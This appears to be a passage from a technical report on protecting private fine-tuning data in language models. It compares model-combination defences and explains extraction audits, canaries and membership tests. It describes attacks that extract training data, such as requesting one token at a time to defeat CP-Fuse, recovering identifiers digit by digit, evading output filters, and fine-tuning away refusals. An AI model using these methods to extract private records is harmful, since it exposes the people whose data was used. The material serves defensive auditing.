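Segal and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each probability with what is typical for that model. They divide it by the geometric mean of the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In the ten-token example, the first model's geometric mean is 0.0157, so the memorised token has a relative probability of 58 and each of the others has 0.64. The second model's relative probabilities are all 1. The smaller of the two models' values is therefore 1 for the memorised token and 0.64 for each of the others. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the memorised token a probability of 1 ÷ 6.73, or 0.15.

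| | Memorised token | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the record | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Model that didn't | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Combined with CP-Δ | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Combined with relative probabilities | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The researchers call the version that uses relative probabilities CP-Δr. In the more extreme case, it gives 0.22, compared with 0.99 for CP-Δ. The idea comes from their earlier paper, *DOMBA* (2024), which is about restricting which users can access which records.

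Real models differ in the probabilities they give to more than one token. Segal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 maths abstracts, then repeated this with 100 of the abstracts removed, averaging each version over 16 training runs. When they ignored the 1,024 tokens that differed most, one prompt in ten still had a token whose relative probability differed by a factor of about eight. Most of these shifts involve tokens that the model would hardly ever choose, so they barely affect its answers, but they weaken the guarantee.

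Their full method, SCP-Δr, removes these small shifts by resetting most tokens to the preferences of the base model from before fine-tuning. For each fine-tuned model, it scores every token by

P(y) × log [R(y) ÷ R₀(y)]

where R is the token's relative probability in the fine-tuned model and R₀ is its relative probability in the base model. A high score means that the token is likely and that fine-tuning made it more so. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens and gives the rest of the vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens in Llama 2, the base model's relative probabilities. It then takes the minimum across the two models and rescales as before.

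Suppose the lawyer's letter mentions a tenant in Larkspur Road. The first model may give "Larkspur" a high probability, but the word is unlikely to be among the second model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so its relative probability in the second model returns to the base model's. The minimum rule then limits the word to about that level. A word like "repair", which both halves of the data made more likely, can be in the top ten for both models and keep its higher probability.

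Segal and colleagues prove a strong limit for tokens that the program resets in this way. A model trained on the record gives the record's next token at most about 1.05 times the probability that a similarly protected model trained without the record would give it, apart from a correction factor that they expect to be small for most prompts. Over ten such tokens, this compounds to a factor of about 1.7. The limit is much weaker for tokens in the top ten, which include many of the ordinary words in a record.

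### Why CP-Fuse remained open to attack

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes CP-Fuse, which tries to fix CP-Δ by taking account of the text so far. CP-Fuse combines the logarithms of the two models' probabilities with weights that change at every token. If the text so far is much more likely under the first model than the second, CP-Fuse gives the second model more weight. The first model can therefore start a memorised passage but has trouble finishing it.

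In tests, CP-Fuse worked better than MemFree, an output filter. Across the 5 per cent of Python outputs with the longest exact matches, the longest match averaged about 1,400 characters or more without protection, about 160 with MemFree and about 70 with CP-Fuse. MemFree also broke some of the code by changing single tokens. On one set of programming problems, its code passed 32 per cent of tests, compared with 47 per cent for CP-Fuse.

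But CP-Fuse can only balance the models over text it has generated itself. An attacker can ask for one token, add it to the prompt and ask for the next. Every request starts with an empty history, so the balancing never begins. Segal and colleagues point out that under this attack CP-Fuse is no better than a version of CP-Δ that uses the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities instead of the minimum.

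The attack is easiest if users can write the opening of the model's reply. An enforced chat template would make the attack harder, but an attacker could still paste the partial text into a message and ask the model to continue it.

### Results on 7-billion-parameter models

Segal and colleagues tested all these methods on Llama 2 and StarCoder, a code model, in versions with 7 billion parameters. They trained each pair of models on separate sets of 3,000 records, usually for 50 passes, so that the models would memorise as much as possible. They then used three attacks:

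- They planted phrases of three random words in one part of the data, three times each, and trained for only five passes. They measured canary exposure, a score for how far a planted phrase stands out from other random phrases, which a later section explains.
- They trained the models on invented names with ten-digit identifiers, then supplied a name and extracted the identifier one digit at a time.
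- They supplied the beginning of a training text and checked whether the model's next token was the right one.

The table also gives the accuracy of next-token predictions on new text. The last two columns are for maths abstracts.

| Method | Canary exposure | Digits recovered, out of 10 | Whole identifiers recovered | Training tokens recovered | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no protection | 28 | 7.4 | 73% | 84% | 47% |
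| CP-Δ, minimum | 8.8 | 2.4 | 15% | 69% | 50% |
| CP-Δ, geometric mean | 23 | 4.1 | 34% | 77% | 51% |
| CP-Fuse | 3.8 | 4.1 | 34% | 77% | 48% |
| CP-Δr | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| SCP-Δr | 1.4 | 0.43 | under 0.1% | 46% | 50% |
| One model, records it never saw | 1.4 | 0.12 | almost none | 38% | 47% |

CP-Δ and CP-Fuse both left a serious leak. An attacker could recover about one in seven identifiers from CP-Δ and one in three from CP-Fuse. With SCP-Δr, the planted phrases were no more exposed than phrases the model had never seen.

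Repeating a phrase also did little harm as long as all its copies were in the same part. When Segal and colleagues planted each phrase ten times, exposure was 1.6 with SCP-Δr and 11 with CP-Δ. Differential privacy's guarantee, by contrast, weakens with every copy.

SCP-Δr didn't remove all traces of the training data. The attacker correctly predicted 46 per cent of tokens in the maths abstracts used for training, compared with 38 per cent in unseen ones. The figures were 60 and 51 per cent for code, and 60 and 45 per cent for stories. Part of each difference may arise because a combined model predicts any text slightly better than a single one. On new stories, though, the combined model was only two percentage points better, so memorisation probably explains most of the difference for stories.

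The identifier attack also worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA, recovering an average of 9.8 of the ten digits without protection and 0.4 with SCP-Δr. LoRA alone is therefore no substitute for this kind of protection if a developer trains for many passes (20 here) at a high learning rate.

### What the method costs

Segal and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but their baseline is a model trained on only half the data. A developer without this defence would train one model on all 6,000 records, and the experiment doesn't include such a model. The baseline was also trained for 50 passes, far more than is sensible for most tasks, and combining two overtrained models may cancel some of their errors. The smoothing step seems to have almost no effect on usefulness. Scores on MMLU were 45.8 per cent with and without it, and a test of instruction-following changed by only 0.2 percentage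 points.

Splitting the data probably harms rare skills most. If only one record covers an unusual point of housing law, only one of the two models learns it, and the combined model suppresses it just as it would suppress an address. Abad and colleagues recommend putting material that isn't sensitive into both parts and splitting only the rest. This requires the developer to know which records are sensitive.

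Training takes about as much computation as before, because each model is trained on half the data. Generating text takes more, because SCP-Δr runs both fine-tuned models and the base model for every token. Three models with 7 billion weights each take up about 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one. The three can run in parallel, so users may notice little delay. Abad and colleagues measured 15.8 tokens per second with two models on one processor and 16.3 with one model. But running models in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation, so a busy service might need up to three times as much hardware.

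Replacing the base model with a fixed list of average token preferences saves one of the three passes, but in the identifier test the attacker then recovered 1.8 digits instead of 0.43. The list doesn't reflect that a digit is likely to come next, so digits look unusually informative and tend to stay in the top ten.

The developer also has to keep the weights private, because anyone who has them can run one fine-tuned model alone and extract its half of the data.

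Even on the developer's servers, the guarantee covers only one query at a time. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy NAF with a very small k and still reveal its entire dataset over enough queries, because each answer can leak a little more. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness. Cohen constructed his example for the proof, and he accepts that NAF may give useful protection in practice.

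### Near-copies in both parts

All these methods assume that at least one model never saw the record or anything equivalent to it. This assumption often fails for post-training data. If a developer randomly splits the data in two, a record and its single near-copy have a 1 in 2 chance of landing in different parts. With five versions of a problem, the chance that both parts contain at least one is 15 in 16.

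This problem mostly did not arise in the experiments. Abad and colleagues kept only one story per title, and they removed descriptive comments from the Python code because repeated comments would have broken the assumption. Segal and colleagues used the same three datasets.

In one test, Abad and colleagues deliberately put some stories in both parts of the data. The table shows the average longest match in the worst 5 per cent of CP-Fuse's outputs.

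| Stories in both parts | Longest exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 26 characters |
| 10% | 30 |
| 33% | 48 |
| 66% | 748 |

Segal and colleagues cite this as evidence that the protection can survive a large overlap. But the result at 33 per cent overlap is hard to explain. Both models had 50 passes to memorise the shared stories, and CP-Fuse isn't designed to suppress text that is likely under both models. If the test included those stories in proportion to their share of the data, the worst 5 per cent of outputs should have contained long copies. Until someone explains why they didn't, developers shouldn't treat a one-third overlap as safe.

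Splitting the data into more parts would help in theory. If the same content appears in m records, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts and train a model on each, so that at least one model has never seen it. For 1,000 versions of the loan question, this would require 1,001 models. Even OLMo 2's 939,000 demonstrations would then give each model fewer than 1,000 records.

Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar records in the same part instead, which a developer could do with the tools for finding near-duplicates. This works for a handful of copies. But if every question about simple interest goes into one part, the other model isn't trained on any of them, and the combined model may lose the skill the developer paid for.

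The method therefore protects details better than it protects templates. In the identifier dataset, for example, all records had the same format and only the names and numbers differed. SCP-Δr hid the numbers even though both models had learned the format. The format itself could still leak, as it could with differential privacy.

Splitting the fine-tuning data also can't hide anything that the base model memorised in pre-training, because both fine-tuned models start with that knowledge.

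### Untested on frontier post-training

Llama 2 and StarCoder both date from 2023, and each experiment used only a few thousand records. None of the experiments involved preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Two models that learn to reason through separate reinforcement-learning runs might approach the same problem differently, and it isn't clear that combining them token by token would produce coherent reasoning.

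Newer research has not filled this gap. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three copyright defences on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but none of them combines models trained on separate data. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) proposes keeping a strong model's outputs close to those of a second model that the developer trusts, without retraining the strong model or splitting its data. To protect private post-training data, the trusted model would have to be trained without that data. It would then lack whatever the data taught, so keeping the two models' outputs very close could undo much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

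## How can a developer test whether its own data can be extracted?

A developer can attack its own model as an outsider would and compare the outputs with the private dataset. To tell memorisation from ordinary learning, it also needs to compare the outputs with similar records that the model never saw. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different prompt or more queries might still work.

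Developers can measure leaks that outsiders cannot confirm on their own. The researchers who extracted text from ChatGPT in 2023 could confirm only passages that were also on the public web, and Anthropic had to confirm that the document Richard Weiss recovered was real. A developer can check every output against every training record. It can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each record, test the version from before fine-tuning, and hold back comparable records before training starts.

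### Simulating the attacker

The developer should start the audit by deciding what access the attacker has, what they already know and how many queries they can make. If it sets these after seeing any results, it may be tempted to stop sampling while the results look good.

An attacker targeting a text-only chatbot might know the subject of the dataset but none of its records, and be able to send up to 100,000 queries. To test against this attacker, the developer should send its queries through the interface its customers use, with the chat template enforced and the filters on. If it plans to release the weights, it should instead run the model without filters and prompt it with only the opening of the chat template, as Barbero and colleagues did with OLMo 2.

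A realistic attacker also uses early results to choose later queries. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the attacker collected 50 replies on each topic, used a small outside model to measure how predictable they were, and dropped the fifth of topics with the most predictable replies before the next round. An audit that spreads its queries evenly across topics may slightly underestimate what such an attacker could recover.

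### Matching outputs with records

Comparing a million outputs with 939,000 records means checking 939 billion pairs. This takes little compute with embeddings, as it does for an output filter that compares meaning, but edit distance is much slower. The standard method compares every character of one text with every character of the other, so a pair of 2,000-character texts takes about 4 million steps. Checking all the pairs this way would take about 2,000 times as many operations as comparing their embeddings.

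The developer can therefore use embeddings to find the 100 closest records to each output, and calculate edit distances only for those. It needs both measures because they often disagree, as they did for the OLMo 2 outputs. Both can miss a tenant's address in an otherwise unrelated answer. The developer can find it by searching the outputs for short runs of tokens from the dataset, as an output filter does.

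There is no standard cut-off for a match. Barbero and colleagues required an embedding score of 0.95, while *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* used 0.85 with a different embedding model. Both teams chose their cut-offs by reading examples. The same score may mean different things with different embedding models, so a developer can't simply copy a published cut-off.

People should read a random sample of pairs just above and below the cut-off, without knowing which records the model trained on. They should judge separately whether the output would be useful to a rival as a training example and whether it reveals anything private. A letter with the lawyer's argument and an invented address would be useful to a rival but reveal nothing private. If many pairs below the cut-off are copies, the developer should lower it and repeat the count. It should then use the same final cut-off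 for every model it compares.

The developer should report both coverage and the share of outputs that match a record, because the two can differ widely. Suppose the developer draws 100,000 outputs from a model trained on 10,000 records. If 2,000 outputs match but they all reproduce the same 50 records, 2 per cent of outputs match and coverage is 0.5 per cent. If 300 outputs match and each reproduces a different record, 0.3 per cent of outputs match but coverage is 3 per cent. The second result is worse for the value of the dataset. Coverage also depends on the number of outputs drawn, so the developer should report that number too.

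### Separating memorisation from generalisation

A model can produce a training record without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with an earlier extraction method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen text. They used it to get Llama 2 to produce both a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but this method can't show that it did.

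The best control is a set of held-out records from the same source. Suppose a developer buys 20,000 maths questions from one supplier, picks 10,000 at random for training and holds back the rest. After fine-tuning, it samples 100,000 outputs from the model and compares them with both groups.

| Group | Questions | Matched by at least one output |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 10,000 | 300 (3%) |
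| Held out | 10,000 | 100 (1%) |

The model never trained on the held-out questions, so it matched 1 per cent of them just by writing plausible questions of the same kind. Without memorisation, it would presumably match about the same share of the training questions. The best estimate of the memorised share is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 per cent, or about 200 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. With only 500 questions in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of 0.3 to 3.7 per cent, which is too wide to be much use for comparing defences.

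The model before fine-tuning is a useful second control. If it matches 0.5 per cent of each group, the two groups were probably equally easy to reproduce at the start. If it matches 2 per cent of the training questions but only 0.5 per cent of the held-out ones, some of the training questions may have been in the pre-training data. The held-out questions are still needed, because subtracting this model's 0.5 per cent from the fine-tuned model's 3 per cent would attribute 2.5 percentage points to memorisation, when part of that difference comes from the model learning to write in the supplier's style.

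Near-duplicates can distort the comparison and make the leak look smaller than it is. If the £12,000 loan question is in the training set and the £15,000 version is held out, the model may match the held-out version because it memorised the £12,000 one. To avoid this, the developer can group all the versions of each problem, then assign whole groups at random to the training set or the held-out set.

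*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* illustrates how much near-duplicates matter. When the researchers deleted only exact copies of passages the original model could complete from the training data, the retrained model still completed about 40 per cent of them. When they also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. The remaining completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and predictable text such as counting.

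Some researchers have concluded from such results that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-copy has in effect seen the text, and that matched controls account for predictable text. Their reply is convincing for a developer with good held-out records, but less useful to an outsider, who often can't tell which texts or near-copies were in the training data.

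### Attackers who know part of a record

Some attackers already have part of a record; a former contractor, for instance, might remember how a letter begins. The developer can simulate such an attack by giving the model the beginning of each record and checking whether it produces the rest.

This test produces false alarms when the ending is easy to guess. If the developer supplies 80 per cent of the 21-word loan question, only "interest does she owe?" remains, and a capable model could guess those words without having seen the question.

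*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often extraction tests give false alarms, using seven open models and 60 recent competition problems, most of which the models couldn't have seen. When given the first 80 per cent of a problem, the models completed it exactly in 8.6 per cent of cases, and in 6.2 per cent of cases for the 30 problems published after all seven models. They never completed a problem exactly when given only 40 or 60 per cent of it. A looser test based on word overlap gave false alarms in 2.1 per cent of cases even when the models received 60 per cent of the problem.

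Length has a similar effect on ordinary text. Cooper and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Half of the passages were in its training data, and half came from articles written later.

| Length of the completion | Training passages completed exactly | Rate for later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
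| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A developer who tested only training passages with 10-token endings would attribute the whole 7.54 per cent to memorisation, although predictable text would be expected to account for about a quarter of it. With 50-token endings, false alarms almost disappear, and the only later passage that the model completed had a copy in the training data.

Anand recommends supplying at most 60 per cent of a problem and leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete. For the loan question, the prompt would be only "A borrower takes out £12,000 at", which could begin many other questions. For records this short, controls are more useful than a minimum length.

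He also suggests comparing the model with models from other developers. A word-overlap test flagged 22.6 per cent of the problems in the public MATH-500 set as memorised by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After he excluded problems that other model families completed nearly as well, 11.4 per cent remained. This comparison suits private datasets particularly well because other developers' models shouldn't have seen the records, unless the supplier sold the same tasks to several customers.

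The test can also miss data that influenced a model. In earlier research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each problem. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it showed almost no such recall in Anand's test. He cautions that the test may have missed a leak, but the result doesn't prove it did, as the later training may have erased the wording.

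### Calculating the chance of extraction

Many memorisation tests have the model pick the most likely token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. Attackers can instead draw many random samples. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference repeated sampling makes.

In one example, a model received the first 50 tokens of a training passage and had to produce the next 50. It got the first 36 right, but ranked the correct token second at the next position. A standard test, which always chooses the most likely token, would have missed this token and found no memorisation. With random sampling, the model produced all 50 tokens correctly 16.2 per cent of the time.

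If a model produces a record with probability p in each independent sample, the chance that the record appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n samples miss the passage. With p = 0.162, six samples give a 65 per cent chance of recovering it, and 17 samples give 95 per cent.

The developer can calculate p without drawing any samples. It feeds the model the record and multiplies the probabilities of the record's tokens, using the same temperature and other sampling settings as the attacker. The table shows what some values of p would mean for attackers with different budgets.

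| Probability per sample | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Adding up these chances for all records gives the expected number an attacker would recover. Suppose that, of 10,000 records, 100 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one sample, 1,000 each have a 1 in a million chance, and the rest have a negligible chance. An attacker with 100,000 samples should recover about 195 records, and one with a million samples about 732. The developer can also see which records are most exposed and remove them before training again.

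Hayes and colleagues tested extraction on 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus. The standard test, which chooses the most likely token at each step, extracted 1.3 per cent of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With random sampling and enough queries, an attacker could extract 9.04 per cent. The standard test can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but random sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every query budget. A developer who used the standard test to choose between two defences could therefore pick the worse one.

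As a control, they repeated the calculation for emails from a spam collection that the model hadn't seen. Of these, 0.3 per cent had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing within 500,000 samples, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails. Spam and office emails differ in style, so held-out Enron emails would have been a better control.

The calculation works only for exact wording and a specific prompt. A loan question that differs from the training example only in the amount counts as a miss, even though a rival could use it just as well. So the developer still needs to draw samples and compare their meaning with the training data.

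Probabilities also make it possible to assess a single record, which the comparison of 3 and 1 per cent can't do. Cooper and colleagues calculate how unusual a record's score is among N held-out records:

(1 + number of held-out records that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose the developer compares the housing lawyer's letter with 999 held-out letters, and the model gives four of them an equal or higher probability. Counting the lawyer's letter as well, the result is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the letter came from the same source as the others and the model hadn't trained on it, a result this low would occur at most 0.5 per cent of the time. With 999 held-out letters, the lowest possible result is 0.1 per cent. A developer who applies that cut-off to 10,000 records should expect about ten false alarms, even if the model has memorised none of them.

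Strong evidence of memorisation doesn't mean that an attacker could extract the text. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older book, but an attacker with 100,000 queries could count on recovering only 12.3 per cent word for word. Some of the remaining passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which at a thousand a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such passages are safe from this attack, but memorised records that the model is unlikely to produce still matter, because later training can make them more likely to appear.

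### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 independent samples and finds no matches. The true rate of matching outputs could still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 3 in 100,000

An attacker who draws 10 million samples in the same way could therefore still expect up to 300 matches. To reduce that limit to one match, the developer would need to draw about 30 million samples without finding a match.

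The calculation is valid only if the matching method finds every copy. If it finds only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises to 3.75 in 100,000. The developer can estimate this share by altering some known records, mixing them with the outputs and counting how many the method finds.

The limit also applies only to the prompt and settings in the test. If a test with the bare chat template extracts nothing, requests by topic might still extract data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the general point that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has memorised nothing.

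The choice of records matters just as much. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million randomly chosen training passages and found no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested it on about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly in one attempt and 9.8 per cent in five attempts. Gemma 2 2B, trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9 and 13.6 per cent.

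The two results are compatible because a random sample mostly contains text that appears only once, and VaultGemma's guarantee weakens with each additional copy of a passage. But Diwan and colleagues couldn't check VaultGemma's training data and didn't test comparable unseen passages, so some of the 7.6 per cent may be text the model could have guessed. Guessing can't explain every case, because one completion was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which looks like a random string.

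A developer who wants to protect the value of a whole dataset can test a random sample of its records. One who wants to keep every record secret should also test the records most likely to leak, such as those with many near-duplicates, and those that would do the most harm if leaked.

### When to repeat the audit

The developer should repeat the audit after each stage of post-training, because a later stage can expose data from an earlier one, as the experiment with Enron email addresses showed. The held-out records have to stay out of every stage, or they no longer work as a control.

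A developer should also repeat the audit after adding a defence, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For an output filter, this means asking for text in capitals or in translation, or for code with renamed variables. For a system that combines two models, it means requesting one token at a time. If the original attack recovers nothing, the defence may only have blocked that particular attack.

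A developer should run its most demanding audit before it releases any weights, because it can't take them back. It should test the exact version it plans to release, without filters or query limits. It should also fine-tune a copy to remove trained refusals and then repeat the extraction test, since an attacker could do the same. Logs of a successful extraction contain private records, so they need the same protection as the dataset.

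### What developers publish

Google has published memorisation rates for several of its models. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from across the training data and compared their next 50 tokens with the original text. It later used the same test on VaultGemma. Google counted a completion as approximately memorised if its edit distance from the original was at most 10 per cent. Gemma 3 models had much lower memorisation rates than earlier models, and approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact copies. An automated scanner found no personal information in the memorised outputs.

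*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar test, which again found lower rates than for earlier models and detected no personal information. It also cites published tests of other models, including Meta's Llama 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes some preventive measures. The company filtered the pre-training data to reduce the risk of recitation, and removed duplicates and certain personal information from the post-training data.

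These figures show little about post-training data, because the Gemma 3 report gives overall rates for each model but no separate rate for post-training records. Post-training data is such a small part of the total that a leak could easily go unnoticed in an overall rate. If a developer sampled a million passages from OLMo 2's training data, drawing from each dataset in proportion to its size, only a few hundred would come from the SFT set. Even if the model had memorised a tenth of those, they would add only a few dozen matches.

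The test also excludes many post-training records because each passage needs at least 100 tokens. The loan question, for example, has about 28. Because the test supplies 50 tokens of the original, it doesn't measure what someone could extract with a chat template or a request for questions on a topic. Developers could fill this gap without revealing private records by publishing coverage for their post-training data, along with the rate for held-out records, the matching rule and the number of samples.

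## How do planted records and membership tests measure leakage?

A developer can plant artificial records in its training data and check whether the finished model gives them higher probabilities than similar records left out of training. Membership tests make the same comparison with real records. Both methods can detect traces of training that are too weak for an attacker to extract. They can also show that a stated privacy guarantee is wrong, but they can't prove that a model is safe.

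### Planting canaries

Suppose the developer writes 2,000 fake letters from tenants, all in the same way. It flips a coin for each letter and adds the letter to the training data only if the coin lands heads. After training, it compares the model's scores for the planted and unplanted letters. Because chance alone decided which letters to plant, a difference too large to be luck must come from training.

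The letters are canaries and contain nobody's real details, so staff can read them freely and plant each one several times. Planting copies of a letter shows what happens to a secret that appears in several records. Testing this with a real tenant's address would be irresponsible.

The planted and unplanted canaries need to be alike. Noor and colleagues compared their 800 planted and 1,000 unplanted email addresses and phone numbers and found no significant difference in length or in the proportion of each type. Such checks can catch mistakes, but choosing at random which canaries to plant is better protection because it also balances properties that nobody thought to check.

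### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues introduced exposure, a widely used score for canaries (planted records), in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They used it to test Google's Smart Compose, a text-suggestion model trained on billions of sequences.

Suppose a canary reads "The door code for the flat is 4831." There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. The developer puts each of them into the sentence, calculates the probability the model gives each version, and ranks them. If the planted code has rank r among N candidates, then

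exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

If 4831 comes tenth, its exposure is 13.3 − 3.3 = 10. An attacker who tried the codes in the model's order would find it on the tenth attempt, while random guessing would take about 5,000 attempts on average. A code in first place has the maximum exposure, 13.3. A random code that the model has never seen is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure averages about 1.4. Segal and colleagues measured the same exposure for phrases protected by SCP-Δr, their method of combining two models. Without protection, the exposure was 28, equivalent to first place among about 270 million candidates.

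Exposure can rise even if the model never writes the code. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to detect slight memorisation that doesn't show up in generated text. The paper also notes that the maximum exposure depends on the set of candidates. An exposure of 13 is close to the maximum for a four-digit code, but the maximum for a ten-digit phone number is 33, so scores for different kinds of secret aren't directly comparable.

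### Canaries written at high temperature

A canary is useful only if training on it has a measurable effect. Ordinary text may be a poor choice because the model already predicts it well. Random tokens are more distinctive, but they can be too hard to learn, especially when LoRA limits how much the model can change.

In June 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a language model writes the canaries at a high temperature. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B for emails that staff at an American energy company might have sent around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, it wrote ordinary business emails, including one about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, an email might begin normally and then drift into nonsense. At 3, most of the text was fragments in many languages. The prompt described only the general kind of email in the dataset, so the canaries didn't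 depend on any private records.

For each temperature, they generated 6,000 canaries and planted a random half of them among about 466,000 Enron emails. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA for one pass and scored each canary by

s = log P(canary, after fine-tuning) − log P(canary, before fine-tuning)

The score is a text's log-probability after fine-tuning minus its log-probability before, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Subtracting the earlier value corrects for how predictable the text was to begin with. Suppose fine-tuning raises a planted canary's log-probability from −240 to −200, and an unplanted one's from −210 to −195. The planted canary scores 40 and the unplanted one 15, even though the unplanted one is still more probable.

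### The leakage measure μ

To turn these scores into a measure of leakage, the developer chooses a threshold and counts how many canaries in each group score above it. The measure is

μ = Φ⁻¹(share of planted canaries above) − Φ⁻¹(share of unplanted canaries above)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. If 50 per cent of the planted canaries and 1 per cent of the unplanted ones are above the threshold, then

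μ = Φ⁻¹(0.50) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = 0 − (−2.33) = 2.33

The attacker's task is then as easy as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are 2.33 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow such curves, a randomly chosen planted canary outscores a randomly chosen unplanted one about 95 per cent of the time, which is an AUC of 0.95.

Mitchell and colleagues report the largest μ over a wide range of thresholds, excluding those with fewer than 30 canaries on either side. Because they take the largest value, even a model that leaked nothing would tend to score slightly above zero. With 3,000 canaries in each group, the highest possible estimate is 7.17, which occurs when the two groups are perfectly separated. Mitchell and colleagues treat a μ above 1.35 as a concerning amount of leakage. At 1.35, a threshold could catch 75 per cent of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25 per cent of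 the others.

### How the canaries compare

Mitchell and colleagues compared their canaries with several older kinds:

- 60 random tokens
- real Enron emails held back from training
- the beginning of a real email with an ending written by a model
- a template filled with an invented person's name, age, address, job and phone number
- two rare tokens that never occur next to each other in the training data, repeated 30 times

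The high-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership results, whether planted once or up to 30 times. Random tokens gave a weaker signal when planted fewer than 30 times.

The best temperature for writing canaries depended on how much of the model was trained. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter version, the smallest LoRA adapter most easily memorised canaries written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, while the largest most easily memorised those written at 2. With full fine-tuning and ten copies of each canary, even random tokens reached the maximum score. A developer who uses the same kind of canary for every model could therefore conclude that a model has good privacy when the canaries were just poorly chosen.

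The best temperature also depends on the attack. Mitchell and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and asked for the next ten, then subtracted the number of unplanted canaries it completed from the number of planted ones. Temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best, probably because a model is more likely to generate text that resembles ordinary language. A developer worried about extraction should therefore include some fairly natural canaries, even though stranger ones are easier to detect.

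### Auditing synthetic data

Some developers keep a fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic text it generates. A canary can influence this text without appearing in it, by making certain words or topics slightly more common. Comparing each synthetic record with each canary would not detect this effect.

To detect it, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned model and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on them. They then scored the original canaries on this second model, which combines many faint traces into one measurable change. The table gives the resulting values of μ.

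| Canaries | Each planted 3 times | Each planted 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.87 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.48 | 2.23 |
| Temperature 2.0 | 0.36 | 2.50 |
| Temperature 3.0 | 0.26 | 2.52 |
| Real beginning, generated ending | 0.39 | 2.04 |
| Real emails | not tested | 1.45 |
| Random tokens | not tested | 0.61 |

An older test, which counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the synthetic text, never scored above 0.27 on the same canaries. Attackers scored much lower with only the synthetic data than with the fine-tuned model. But with ten copies of each canary, releasing only synthetic data didn't hide which canaries were in the training data.

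The paper's pseudocode also lists the planted canaries among the second model's training data, which would make the test meaningless. This is probably a mistake, because a model trained directly on the canaries should have scored much higher with three copies.

### From an audit to a lower bound on ε

If an audit detects training records better than a stated ε allows, the true ε must be higher. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, give the standard formula. Write α for the share of unplanted canaries that the auditor wrongly flags and β for the share of planted ones the auditor misses. Then ε is at least the larger of

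log [(1 − δ − α) ÷ β] and log [(1 − δ − β) ÷ α]

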